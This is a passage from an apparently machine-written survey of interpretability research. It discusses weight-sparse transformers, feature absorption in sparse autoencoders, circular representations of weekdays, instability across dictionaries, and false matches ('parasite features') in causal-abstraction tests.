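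Small circuits can still overlap a great deal, as a rough calculation shows. If every behaviour needed 200 neurons of its own, the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would be enough for about 2,300 behaviours. Suppose instead that each behaviour used 200 neurons chosen at random. Any two behaviours would have only about an 8 per cent chance of sharing a neuron, so a researcher who compared a handful of circuits would probably find them separate. But with 10,000 behaviours, the average neuron would belong to more than four circuits. Real circuits are not random, but the example shows that finding separate clusters for a small high-level model is weak evidence that they would stay separate for a large one, such as a person's picture of the world.

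*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* cites similar findings that other components of networks can have different functions on different kinds of input, and argues for testing components on the full range of training data.

### Training a network with mostly zero weights

If ordinary training spreads concepts over shared neurons, one could train networks differently. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

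They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that still performed well with all other nodes fixed at their averages over the training data. This is stricter than using averages over the task's own prompts, which would preserve what those prompts have in common. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

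The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP activates on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The two high-level variables, where the string began and which mark closes it, therefore each correspond to one neuron, so no rotation or dictionary is needed to find them.

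The circuit for closing bracketed lists shows how a detailed account can correct the high-level model. The network stores the average of an open-bracket signal over the preceding text, rather than the variable for nesting depth that we would expect. Two open brackets in the last 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in the last 40 give 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would treat a long nested list as flat. It did, closing such lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

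Even these circuits aren't isolated from the rest of the network. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some of its nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally useful to a network, or that much wider models might remove it.

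### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers writes that the method guarantees sparse interactions without interference weights, but at "a terrible cost".

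They don't expect the method to produce competitive models, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate each layer's activations between the two models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. A bridge resembles an SAE whose latents also have to work as the variables of a second network, so it can have reconstruction error too.

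In a comment on leogao's announcement of the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to circuits such as those for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception. This would save computing power, but by the earlier argument, clusters that are separate on that range may overlap on a wider one.

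### Do the small circuits match the model?

The search for a circuit selects for good performance and small size, but not for working the way the full model does. A mask could therefore select nodes that solve the task by a different mechanism. Gao and colleagues guard against this by removing the circuit from the full model, which severely damages performance. That shows the nodes are necessary, but not that they interact in the full model as they do in the circuit.

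A stricter test, causal scrubbing, requires that any two values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. If a neuron's positive values all mean "double quotation mark", swapping one for another shouldn't affect the answer. Such swaps are close to the interchange interventions of causal abstraction. Gao and colleagues report that their models pass this part of the test on some tasks but far from all.

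In February 2026, Jacob Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results and presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's computations. If so, the small circuits are readable algorithms for the tasks but not reliable abstractions of the networks.

A second follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights without choosing a task. It covers sparse models, including one trained on code, and compares them with ordinary models, including Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in ordinary models. The study also notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

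## First letters and weekdays: when latents are not the right units

Many latents have labels, such as "the word starts with S", that could also be variables in a person's model of a text. Researchers can check such a label thoroughly only if they know the concept's true value for every input, as they do for first letters and weekdays.

### A latent with exceptions

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, had Gemma-2-2B name the first letters of words. Each prompt gave a few solved examples and ended with a new word. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that reads the answer along a single direction, on the residual stream's activations at the new word. They then searched the public GemmaScope dictionaries, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, for the latent whose reading direction was most similar to each probe's.

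For each letter, one or a few latents clearly stood out, but no dictionary's latents classified words as well as the probes did. In the sparsest dictionaries, a letter's latent was rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In the densest dictionaries, it missed few of the right words but was often active on the wrong ones.

In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are on S words with the share of S words that activate it, is 0.81 out of 1. But it is not active on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, is active instead.

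Latent 1085 also supplies the letter. Its writing direction has an overlap of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. After they removed the S direction from what latent 1085 writes, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, in which a specific latent absorbs the direction of a more general feature and the general latent is off whenever the specific one is on.

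### How common absorption is

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues find every latent that works as a classifier for a letter, because a letter can have more than one. They then collect the words on which all of these latents are off but the probe is right, and estimate the effect of setting each active latent to zero. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect overlaps the probe's direction by more than 0.025 and its effect is larger than the second-largest by at least 1. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

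Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and smaller sets they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They graph the rates but don't state averages. The rates rise with the size and sparsity of the dictionary and vary widely between letters, but show no obvious pattern across layers.

The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out words on which the letter's latent is weaker but still active and words for which two latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops at layer 17, because around layer 18 attention moves the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, and changes at the word no longer affect the answer.

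Chanin and colleagues also tried to edit the letter by setting the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and giving the latent for another letter its usual strength. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would explain this, because zeroing the latent for S can't remove the S from a word whose own latent supplies it. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

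### Why training favours absorption

Absorption can occur without superposition. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Each latent matched one feature when the features occurred independently. But when the second feature occurred only with the first, the first feature's latent was off whenever both were present.

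They also prove that absorption reduces the training loss. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "is the word *short*", perpendicular and of length 1. The number δ measures absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

- latent 1 reads along a − δb and writes along a
- latent 2 reads along b and writes along b + δa

For any other S word, the activation is a, and the latents are 1 and 0. For "short", the activation is a + b, and the latents are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the activity penalty for "short" is proportional to 2 − δ, so it is lowest when absorption is complete.

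This penalty leaves out the lengths of the writing directions, which the penalty for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs included. The incentive remains when they are included, because the penalty for "short" becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Using a single latent for both France and Europe reduces the penalty by the same amount.

Absorption also occurred in an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents and has no activity penalty, because merging two features frees a place for a third. When the second feature occurred without the first in 5 per cent of cases, absorption still occurred but was partial. The first latent had a strength of 1.00 when only the first feature was present and 0.67 when both were.

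### One latent in two clusters

Chanin and colleagues don't discuss causal abstraction, but their result implies that clusters of latents can overlap. Suppose a high-level model has one variable for the word and another for its first letter. The letter's cluster must include latent 1085 as well as latent 6510, because otherwise it would not encode the first letter of "short". The word's cluster must also include latent 1085, so the two clusters overlap, as those for New York City and Buffalo would if they shared a latent for New York state.

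In the pair of latents with complete absorption, setting latent 2 to zero to remove the word also removes its first letter. We can't use these latents to keep the word and remove the letter either, for example to find out what the model would do if it represented "short" without an initial S. The layer has a state for this, b alone, but the latents can only produce it if latent 2 is 1 and latent 1 is −1, and a ReLU never produces a negative value. If the encoder receives b, it returns the same code as for "short", and the decoder adds the S back.

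A rotation that gives a and b one coordinate each can represent all four combinations, so the overlap in this example comes from the dictionary, not the network.

If latents 6510 and 1085 were put into one cluster, as Xia and Bareinboim suggested for the votes of the company board, the high-level model could no longer treat the word and its letter as separate variables. The latent for every other word with an absorbed letter would also need to join the cluster.

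A letter's cluster can contain several latents, as long as none of them is also needed for another variable. In a dictionary for layer 0, for example, the letter L has one latent for lower-case words and another for capitalised ones.

### Weekdays on a circle

For some concepts, a cluster of several latents is the natural choice. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that a single direction can't represent. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, and two breeds of dog never occur together.

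To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar writing directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and applied statistical tests for irreducibility to the resulting points. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In each, the points formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

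Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 and 10, about as many as expected from guessing.

They then intervened on the activation at the name of the day in the two larger models. A probe learned to map day number α to the point

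(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)),

using only the five directions in which the activations vary most. The researchers changed the activation so that the probe gave the point for a different day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation, and usually more effectively than replacing all five directions. The effect disappeared at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

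Intervening on the plane that the SAE had found in layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well as using a probe trained without the SAE. The original answer then scored on average 2.01 lower than the new one, compared with 2.58 lower for the probe. In layer 6, the original answer still scored 2.32 lower with the SAE's plane, but 0.03 higher with the layer 8 probe. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggest that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

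These interventions show that the circle is enough to determine the day in this task, but they don't show that changing the day leaves other information intact, because the method replaces the rest of the activation with an average. Addition modulo 7 is only an approximate abstraction of Mistral, which gets 18 of the 49 weekday problems wrong without intervention.

### Merging latents into one variable

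Two rotated coordinates can represent a circle centred on the origin, but two latents cover less than half of it because latents can't be negative. Three latents could cover all of it, usually with two active at once. Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty instead favours many latents with neighbouring directions. In the extreme case, each weekday has its own latent, and only one is active at a time.

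None of these seven latents would be a variable that researchers could set independently. Suppose the days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. If a researcher switches on the Thursday latent in a sentence about Monday and leaves the Monday latent on, the two directions add up to a vector of length 0.45 pointing halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. To swap the day correctly, the researcher has to change the whole group. Merging the seven latents into one cluster loses nothing here, because a person's causal model also has a single variable for the day.

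But researchers first have to find the group. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for curved sets of values in general. They found such sets for days, temperatures, ages and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, and moving activations between neighbouring values changed the model's output smoothly.

They distinguish two ways in which an SAE can represent a curved set. In capture, the same small group of latents is active for every value, and their directions together span the space that contains the set. In tiling, each latent covers one region, as the latents for single weekdays do. They report that SAEs usually learn a fragmented mix of the two, called dilution.

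In an artificial test with 512 latents and known curved sets in 128 dimensions, the latents captured the sets best when about four were active at a time. With fewer, unrelated sets shared latents, so their clusters would overlap. With more, many redundant latents were active at every point.

To recover the groups afterwards, Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that are active together unusually often or rarely. They found that similar writing directions aren't always enough to identify a group. On the idealised circle, for example, neighbouring days have an overlap of 0.62, but Monday and Thursday have one of −0.90. Their method recovered all the groups in the artificial data, but they warn that latents which respond to a mixture of things make it unreliable in real models.

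### Dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary adds some concepts missing from a smaller one, but it also represents some of the same information in a different form. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two GemmaScope SAEs. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents reduced the reconstruction error, so they contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others increased it, because the smaller SAE already represented their information in another form. For GPT-2, an overlap of 0.7 with the nearest latent in the smaller SAE roughly separated the two kinds.

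Some latents in the larger SAEs combined several latents from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, so the sparsity penalty favours it even if colour and shape are independent.

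The large dictionary is worse for causal abstraction than the small one. In the small dictionary, colour and shape have separate clusters of three latents each. In the large one, changing a blue square into a red square means switching off one combined latent and switching on another, and each also determines the shape. Colour and shape both depend on all nine latents, so the latents cannot be divided into one cluster for colour and another for shape.

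Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second SAE on the writing directions of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into components including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that larger SAEs are unlikely to converge on one correct set of units, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

SAEs with the same size and training data can still learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. With 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents appeared across seeds. They observed this problem in three language models. SAEs that keep a fixed number of active latents varied more across seeds than those with a ReLU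 and an activity penalty, even at the same sparsity.

The missing 70 per cent may matter less than one would expect from its size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each latent would have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable latents provided most of what was needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. In an artificial model, training runs with different seeds recovered the same subspace but divided it into different latents.

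One SAE might place its latents exactly on the seven days of the weekday circle and another might place them halfway between the days, although both describe the same plane. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents.

Researchers have to specify an abstraction's low-level variables, and a statement such as "latent 6510 belongs to the first letter's cluster" may have no equivalent in a second dictionary. If the subspace stays the same across dictionaries, it is a safer variable than a latent. Researchers can repeat an intervention with several dictionaries to check that the result doesn't depend on which one they use.

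### Quantities that don't depend on the dictionary

Dhor and Chen (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Structure* that the training objective causes the variation between dictionaries. An SAE's loss depends on the activations of one layer and not on the computations that produce and use them, so nothing in it selects for the units the network uses.

They propose measuring something else. They treat the layers as successive moments in time and choose a list of functions of the activation, for which they look for fixed matrices A and B such that

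values at the next layer = A × (values at this layer) + B × (input from attention).

If such matrices exist, describing the same functions in different coordinates changes A but not its eigenvalues, which are the factors by which A stretches certain directions. Dhor and Chen prove that one can estimate these eigenvalues from M samples with an error proportional to 1/√M, so four times as much data halves the error. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the error fell as M to the power −0.506, close to the predicted −0.5. They also designed a training penalty for features that the next layer carries outside the dictionary's span. At the same sparsity, the distance between the eigenvalues from two halves of a split was 41 per cent smaller with the penalty.

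But researchers can't tell from the eigenvalues what the network represents. In the task about Mary, John and the drink, the corresponding directions predicted the effects of interventions better than random directions did, but worse than the directions in which the activations vary most. A test for whether two models share a structure also classed two models with the same architecture, trained from different seeds, as distinct. Dhor and Chen conclude that the object they can identify differs from the one people can interpret. The variables in a high-level model must have a meaning, and researchers must be able to set them, but eigenvalues meet neither requirement.

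### Nested dictionaries

The most direct remedy for absorption is to change what the SAE has to reconstruct. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest contains only the first few latents, and each larger one adds more latents to the one before it. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the loss adds up their errors.

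This penalizes absorption, because the smallest dictionary has no room for a latent for "short". If its latent for S were off on that word, its reconstruction would lack the S direction. In a toy model where specific features always occur together with a general one, a standard SAE showed absorption and the Matryoshka SAE avoided it.

The theory behind this is incomplete. *HiPACE* (2026) shows that when the smallest dictionary has a single latent, that latent matches the general feature only under an extra assumption, for example about how the data are centred. If the latent does match, another latent for a specific detail of strength α reduces the squared error by α², so the SAE uses it only if the penalty for one more active latent is below α². With a penalty of 0.3, the SAE would leave a detail of strength 0.5 in the reconstruction error, because 0.5² is only 0.25.

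*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had substantially less feature absorption, splitting and combination than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. However, the method doesn't eliminate these problems or guarantee that important latents reappear across training runs or levels of sparsity.

### Latents that represent an operation

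In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared a Matryoshka SAE with two other designs to test whether a latent has the same effect in every context. They studied one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. They distinguish value-like latents, which represent stable information such as a city's country, from pointer-like latents, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word.

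They selected value-like latents with a mask that changes a city's country, as in the RAVEL tests. To find pointer-like latents, they used tasks such as repeating the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence, and kept the latents active in at least 90 per cent of the examples. The two groups had no latents in common. In one task, removing nine pointer-like latents from the TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, whereas removing nine similarly active latents reduced it to 93.6 per cent on average.

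The researchers then removed one latent at a time in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. The table gives the results for the value-like latents.

| | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents selected for country | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Latents active in enough contexts to analyse | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Same direction of effect in every context | 5 | 14 | 6 |
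| Effects with some low-dimensional structure | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |

On this measure, the Matryoshka SAE did no better than the TopK SAE. Pointer-like latents were even less consistent. Of 239 selections across tasks and designs, only three had effects in a single direction and three had effects within a few dimensions.

The first row may be the more serious problem for causal abstraction. For the single variable "country", the mask needed about a fifth of the ReLU dictionary and 4 to 6 per cent of the other two. Clusters that large leave little room for separate clusters for other attributes.

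A latent can still be a valid unit, however, if its effect on the output varies with context. In the weekday task, the day is a legitimate variable, but changing Monday to Tuesday changes the answer from Wednesday to Thursday if the prompt asks for two days later, and from Thursday to Friday if it asks for three. A high-level model predicts these differences, so the latent's effect should match the model's prediction in each context.

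Pointer-like latents pose a different problem. A latent that is active whenever the model copies a word corresponds at most to a switch that turns copying on, because it doesn't represent the word. The copying itself is a mechanism, and researchers can't learn which word the model will copy by setting this latent to another value.

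## Gender that seems to control verb number: matches that are not there

Rotations, dictionaries and other translations give researchers far more candidate variables than neuron clusters do. This also makes it easier to find variables that pass an interchange test but play no part in the network's own computation.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with a language model that correctly continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They imagine adding a neuron to one of its layers. The neuron records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. Even so, the layer can have an axis along which replacing a masculine subject's value with a feminine subject's changes "is" to "are".

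### Tilting the axis

A numerical example with a simplified layer shows how. Suppose later layers read the subject's grammatical number from one coordinate, n, which is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. They produce "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. The gender neuron, g, is −2 for masculine subjects and 2 for feminine ones. "The man next to the counter" has the state (g, n) = (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" has the state (2, −1). Both subjects are singular, so the model continues both with "is".

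Now we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the first new axis points halfway between gender and number. The coordinate along this axis is 0.707(g + n), which is −2.12 for the man and 0.71 for the woman. With the man as base and the woman as source, an interchange intervention raises this coordinate by 2.83, which adds 2 to both g and n. The state becomes (0, 1), and the model outputs "are". With the roles reversed, the intervention subtracts 2 from both, the state becomes (0, −3), and the model outputs "is".

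These swaps work because the tilted axis turns a difference in g into a change in n. The model doesn't use gender to choose the verb, since we could delete the gender neuron without changing any answer, but a researcher who looked only at these swaps might conclude that it does.

A rotation can do this only if the gender signal is strong enough. If g were −1 or 1, the same swap would add only 1 to n, bringing it to 0, the boundary between "is" and "are".

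### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe such cases with two kinds of direction. Along a discriminative direction, every state with the feature lies on one side of a threshold and every state without it lies on the other. Pushing the state far enough one way along a steering direction produces one answer, and pushing it far enough the opposite way produces the other. In the example, g is the discriminative direction and n is the steering direction.

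A parasite feature is a supposed variable that an alignment map creates by linking two such directions, even though they are causally independent in the network. (An alignment map is Sutter and colleagues' term for a bijective translation that researchers learn in order to match a network to an algorithm.) They admit that causal independence is hard to define in a neural network, but suggest that two directions should generally count as independent if they represent unrelated properties of the data, as gender and verb number do in English, or if moving along one doesn't affect how the other controls the output.

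Linear maps that can stretch space as well as rotate it make the link easier. For any invertible linear map, swapping the first coordinate gives

new state = base + (r·(source − base))w,

where r is the direction along which the map reads the coordinate and w is the direction along which it writes the change. In a rotation, r and w are the same. In a general linear map they can differ, as long as r·w = 1. We can therefore read gender alone, with r = (1, 0), and write to both coordinates, with w = (1, 1). Even if g is only −1 or 1, the swap then takes the man from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the model answers "are".

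Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under fairly mild conditions. With w = (1, λ), λ must be large enough that a change of gender changes the verb, but small enough that the differences between two men or two women don't. Suppose the output is reliable once n is beyond 0.5 in either direction, every prompt has n = −1, and the magnitude of g ranges from 0.95 to 1.05. Subjects of different gender differ in g by at least 1.9, so λ must exceed 1.5/1.9, or about 0.79. Subjects of the same gender differ by at most 0.1, so λ must be below 0.5/0.1 = 5. Any value in between works. A second theorem covers rotations, which can't amplify a difference and so need a wider gap between the two groups.

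The proofs also assume, though the theorems don't state it, that the network agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes. If base and source are the same sentence, a swap changes nothing under any map. The model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", but the gender algorithm predicts "are", so a test that includes such pairs would reject this match. It wouldn't reject the more dangerous kind of parasite feature, one in an algorithm that gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

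### Dormant directions

Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda had described a related problem in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They showed that an intervention on a subspace can work by combining two directions: one that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant one that affects the output but never varies on ordinary inputs.

For example, suppose three neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is always x, and the network computes it with the third neuron alone. If the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, swapping the coordinate along the axis halfway between the first two neurons adds 2 to each of them, so the state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had transferred x. But the swap left the third neuron unchanged and changed the output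 by activating the second neuron, which is 0 on every input.

Makelov and his co-authors called such results interpretability illusions and argued that they misrepresent the network because they use activity that later layers don't read. Wu and colleagues, including Makelov's co-author Atticus Geiger, replied in 2024 that using such activity isn't a fault in itself. A network may write a feature along a direction that later layers read only in part. Suppose it writes the subject's number along (0.8, 0.6), and the next layer reads only the first neuron. Changing the state along (0.8, 0.6) also changes the second neuron, but so does changing the subject from singular to plural.

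The reply is convincing for cases like this one, so we can't identify a false match by its use of ignored activity. A better sign is a swap that produces a state no input produces, as in the three-neuron example. Parasite features don't always show this sign. In the linear version of the gender example, the swap takes the man to (1, 1), which is also the model's ordinary state for "The women next to the counter". Sutter and colleagues therefore regard the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features, in which the steering direction is dormant.

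### Any network, any algorithm

Non-linear maps have far more freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if researchers allow any bijective map, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with texts of finite length.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that produces it.
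- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The match covers all interchange interventions because a swap usually combines coordinates from two inputs into a combination that neither input has, and an unrestricted map can assign almost any state of the layer to this new combination, including one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network needs only distinct states and reachable outputs. The fifth condition is necessary because swapping an input with itself leaves the network's answer unchanged.

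The experiments used reversible neural networks as maps. On the equality task, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, whereas with rotations it drops in deeper layers. The most complex maps also reached over 80 per cent IIA on small untrained networks, where rotations had stayed at chance.

For the task about Mary, John and the drink, the algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia language models of every size tested. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage of training. This is possible because random pairs of inputs rarely include an input paired with itself, so IIA barely measures the network's ordinary accuracy.

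Simpler maps were more informative. As training progressed, maps with one or two layers also began to match the algorithm, and the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance. This suggests training makes the variable easier to reach. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

A strict limit on maps may hide variables that a network stores in a non-linear form, while a loose one may produce matches with no basis in the network. The study finds no principled way to choose between them. Its authors lean towards linear maps on the evidence from training, but say they can't justify this formally.

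### Agreement and addition

*Parasite Features* tests whether false matches also occur with maps that are only slightly freer than rotations. Its maps rotate the whole layer and then stretch one plane, which adds only three adjustable numbers. Researchers then swap a single coordinate in that plane.

The first task was the nonsensical one from the thought experiment. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on Pythia-1B to make a feminine subject lead to a plural verb and a masculine subject to a singular one, although all subjects were singular. They used 400 sentence pairs for training and 50 new pairs for testing. If both subjects had the same gender, the swap was supposed to leave the verb unchanged.

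The stretched maps strongly affected the verb in many layers. Plain rotations also had some effect, but less consistently. The advantage of stretching varied between two other models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, a rotation made the intended verb form about 8 times more likely relative to the other form, and a stretched map about 17 times. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation did just as well as a stretched map, at about 13 times compared with 12. (These multiples are converted from the paper's logarithmic scores.) A 13-fold change is a large effect, given that gender doesn't determine verb number in English. It needn't change the model's answer, though, because the model may have preferred "is" by more than that.

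In the second task, the high-level model looked plausible. Its variable was the carried digit in two-digit addition, as in *MIB*. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has none, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99 per cent of such sums, but rotations had failed to find the carry in the model. Sutter and colleagues trained a stretched map on 34,400 pairs, and it succeeded on new sums.

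Three further tests suggest that this result is not evidence of the carry, although the result alone would make it look as if the carry exists and the earlier maps were too weak to find it.

In the first, swapping the supposed carry had to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The map succeeded in at least 96.6 per cent of cases for each of these numbers. With the number 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 gives 88. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 3, so we can't use a map that finds one to determine whether the model has a carry worth 10.

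For the second test, Sutter and colleagues moved the state to points all over the stretched plane and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer. The plot for gender and verb number showed the same pattern. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on genuine subject–verb agreement. There, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so the direction that separated the inputs also changed the output.

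The third test removed the whole plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing random planes. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model without the carry should make many more mistakes than this. The test isn't conclusive, because other parts of a network can compensate for a missing one, and the carry may also exist elsewhere in Llama in a non-linear form. Still, the tests undermine the claim that this coordinate is the carry.

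### Which maps should count

Philosophers have debated this problem before. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a system implements a program whenever its states can be paired with the program's states, almost everything implements almost every program. Later accounts also required the system's parts to have the right causal effects on one another. The theorem about non-linear maps shows that this requirement isn't enough if we may redescribe the parts freely.

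Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this conclusion in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). In their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation. They are willing to allow any translation because a successful match always lets researchers set each high-level variable and predict the result. But they distinguish a true claim that a network implements an algorithm from a good explanation of the network's behaviour.

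They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the equality task that has two intermediate variables, the equality of the left pair and the final answer, but none for the right pair. We can still recover right equality, because the right pair is equal exactly when the two stored values agree. A bijective translation therefore turns this circuit into the tree algorithm with its two separate equalities. To set left equality to False in the original circuit, we have to fix the first variable and also rewire the second so that it is True exactly when the right pair differs. The circuit passes the test, but many people would say it doesn't really compute the tree.

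Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about explanation. If we only wanted to control one network on a fixed set of inputs, a complicated translation would be as good as a simple one. Usually we also want to predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training. A child who has learned the tree algorithm with shapes and faces should also manage arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. Similarly, an algorithm we find in a network helps us predict its behaviour only if new inputs set the variables correctly, which is more likely if the network uses those variables. They see this as a partial justification for linear maps, but expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks.

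The experiments support part of this defence. In the task with the names, non-linear maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training. A researcher who tested on new names would have rejected the match. (Geiger and colleagues also write that the non-linear maps were strikingly hard to find. This seems to fit only the algorithm that remembers the first object, where IIA stayed near 50 per cent. For the others, the search was successful.)

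Parasite features are harder to exclude this way, because they can generalise to new inputs. In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment meaning positive and food negative. On words that the map had never seen, swapping the topic made the intended sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The map can generalise because the model already distinguishes concerts from breakfasts and has a direction for sentiment, so the map only has to add the link between them.

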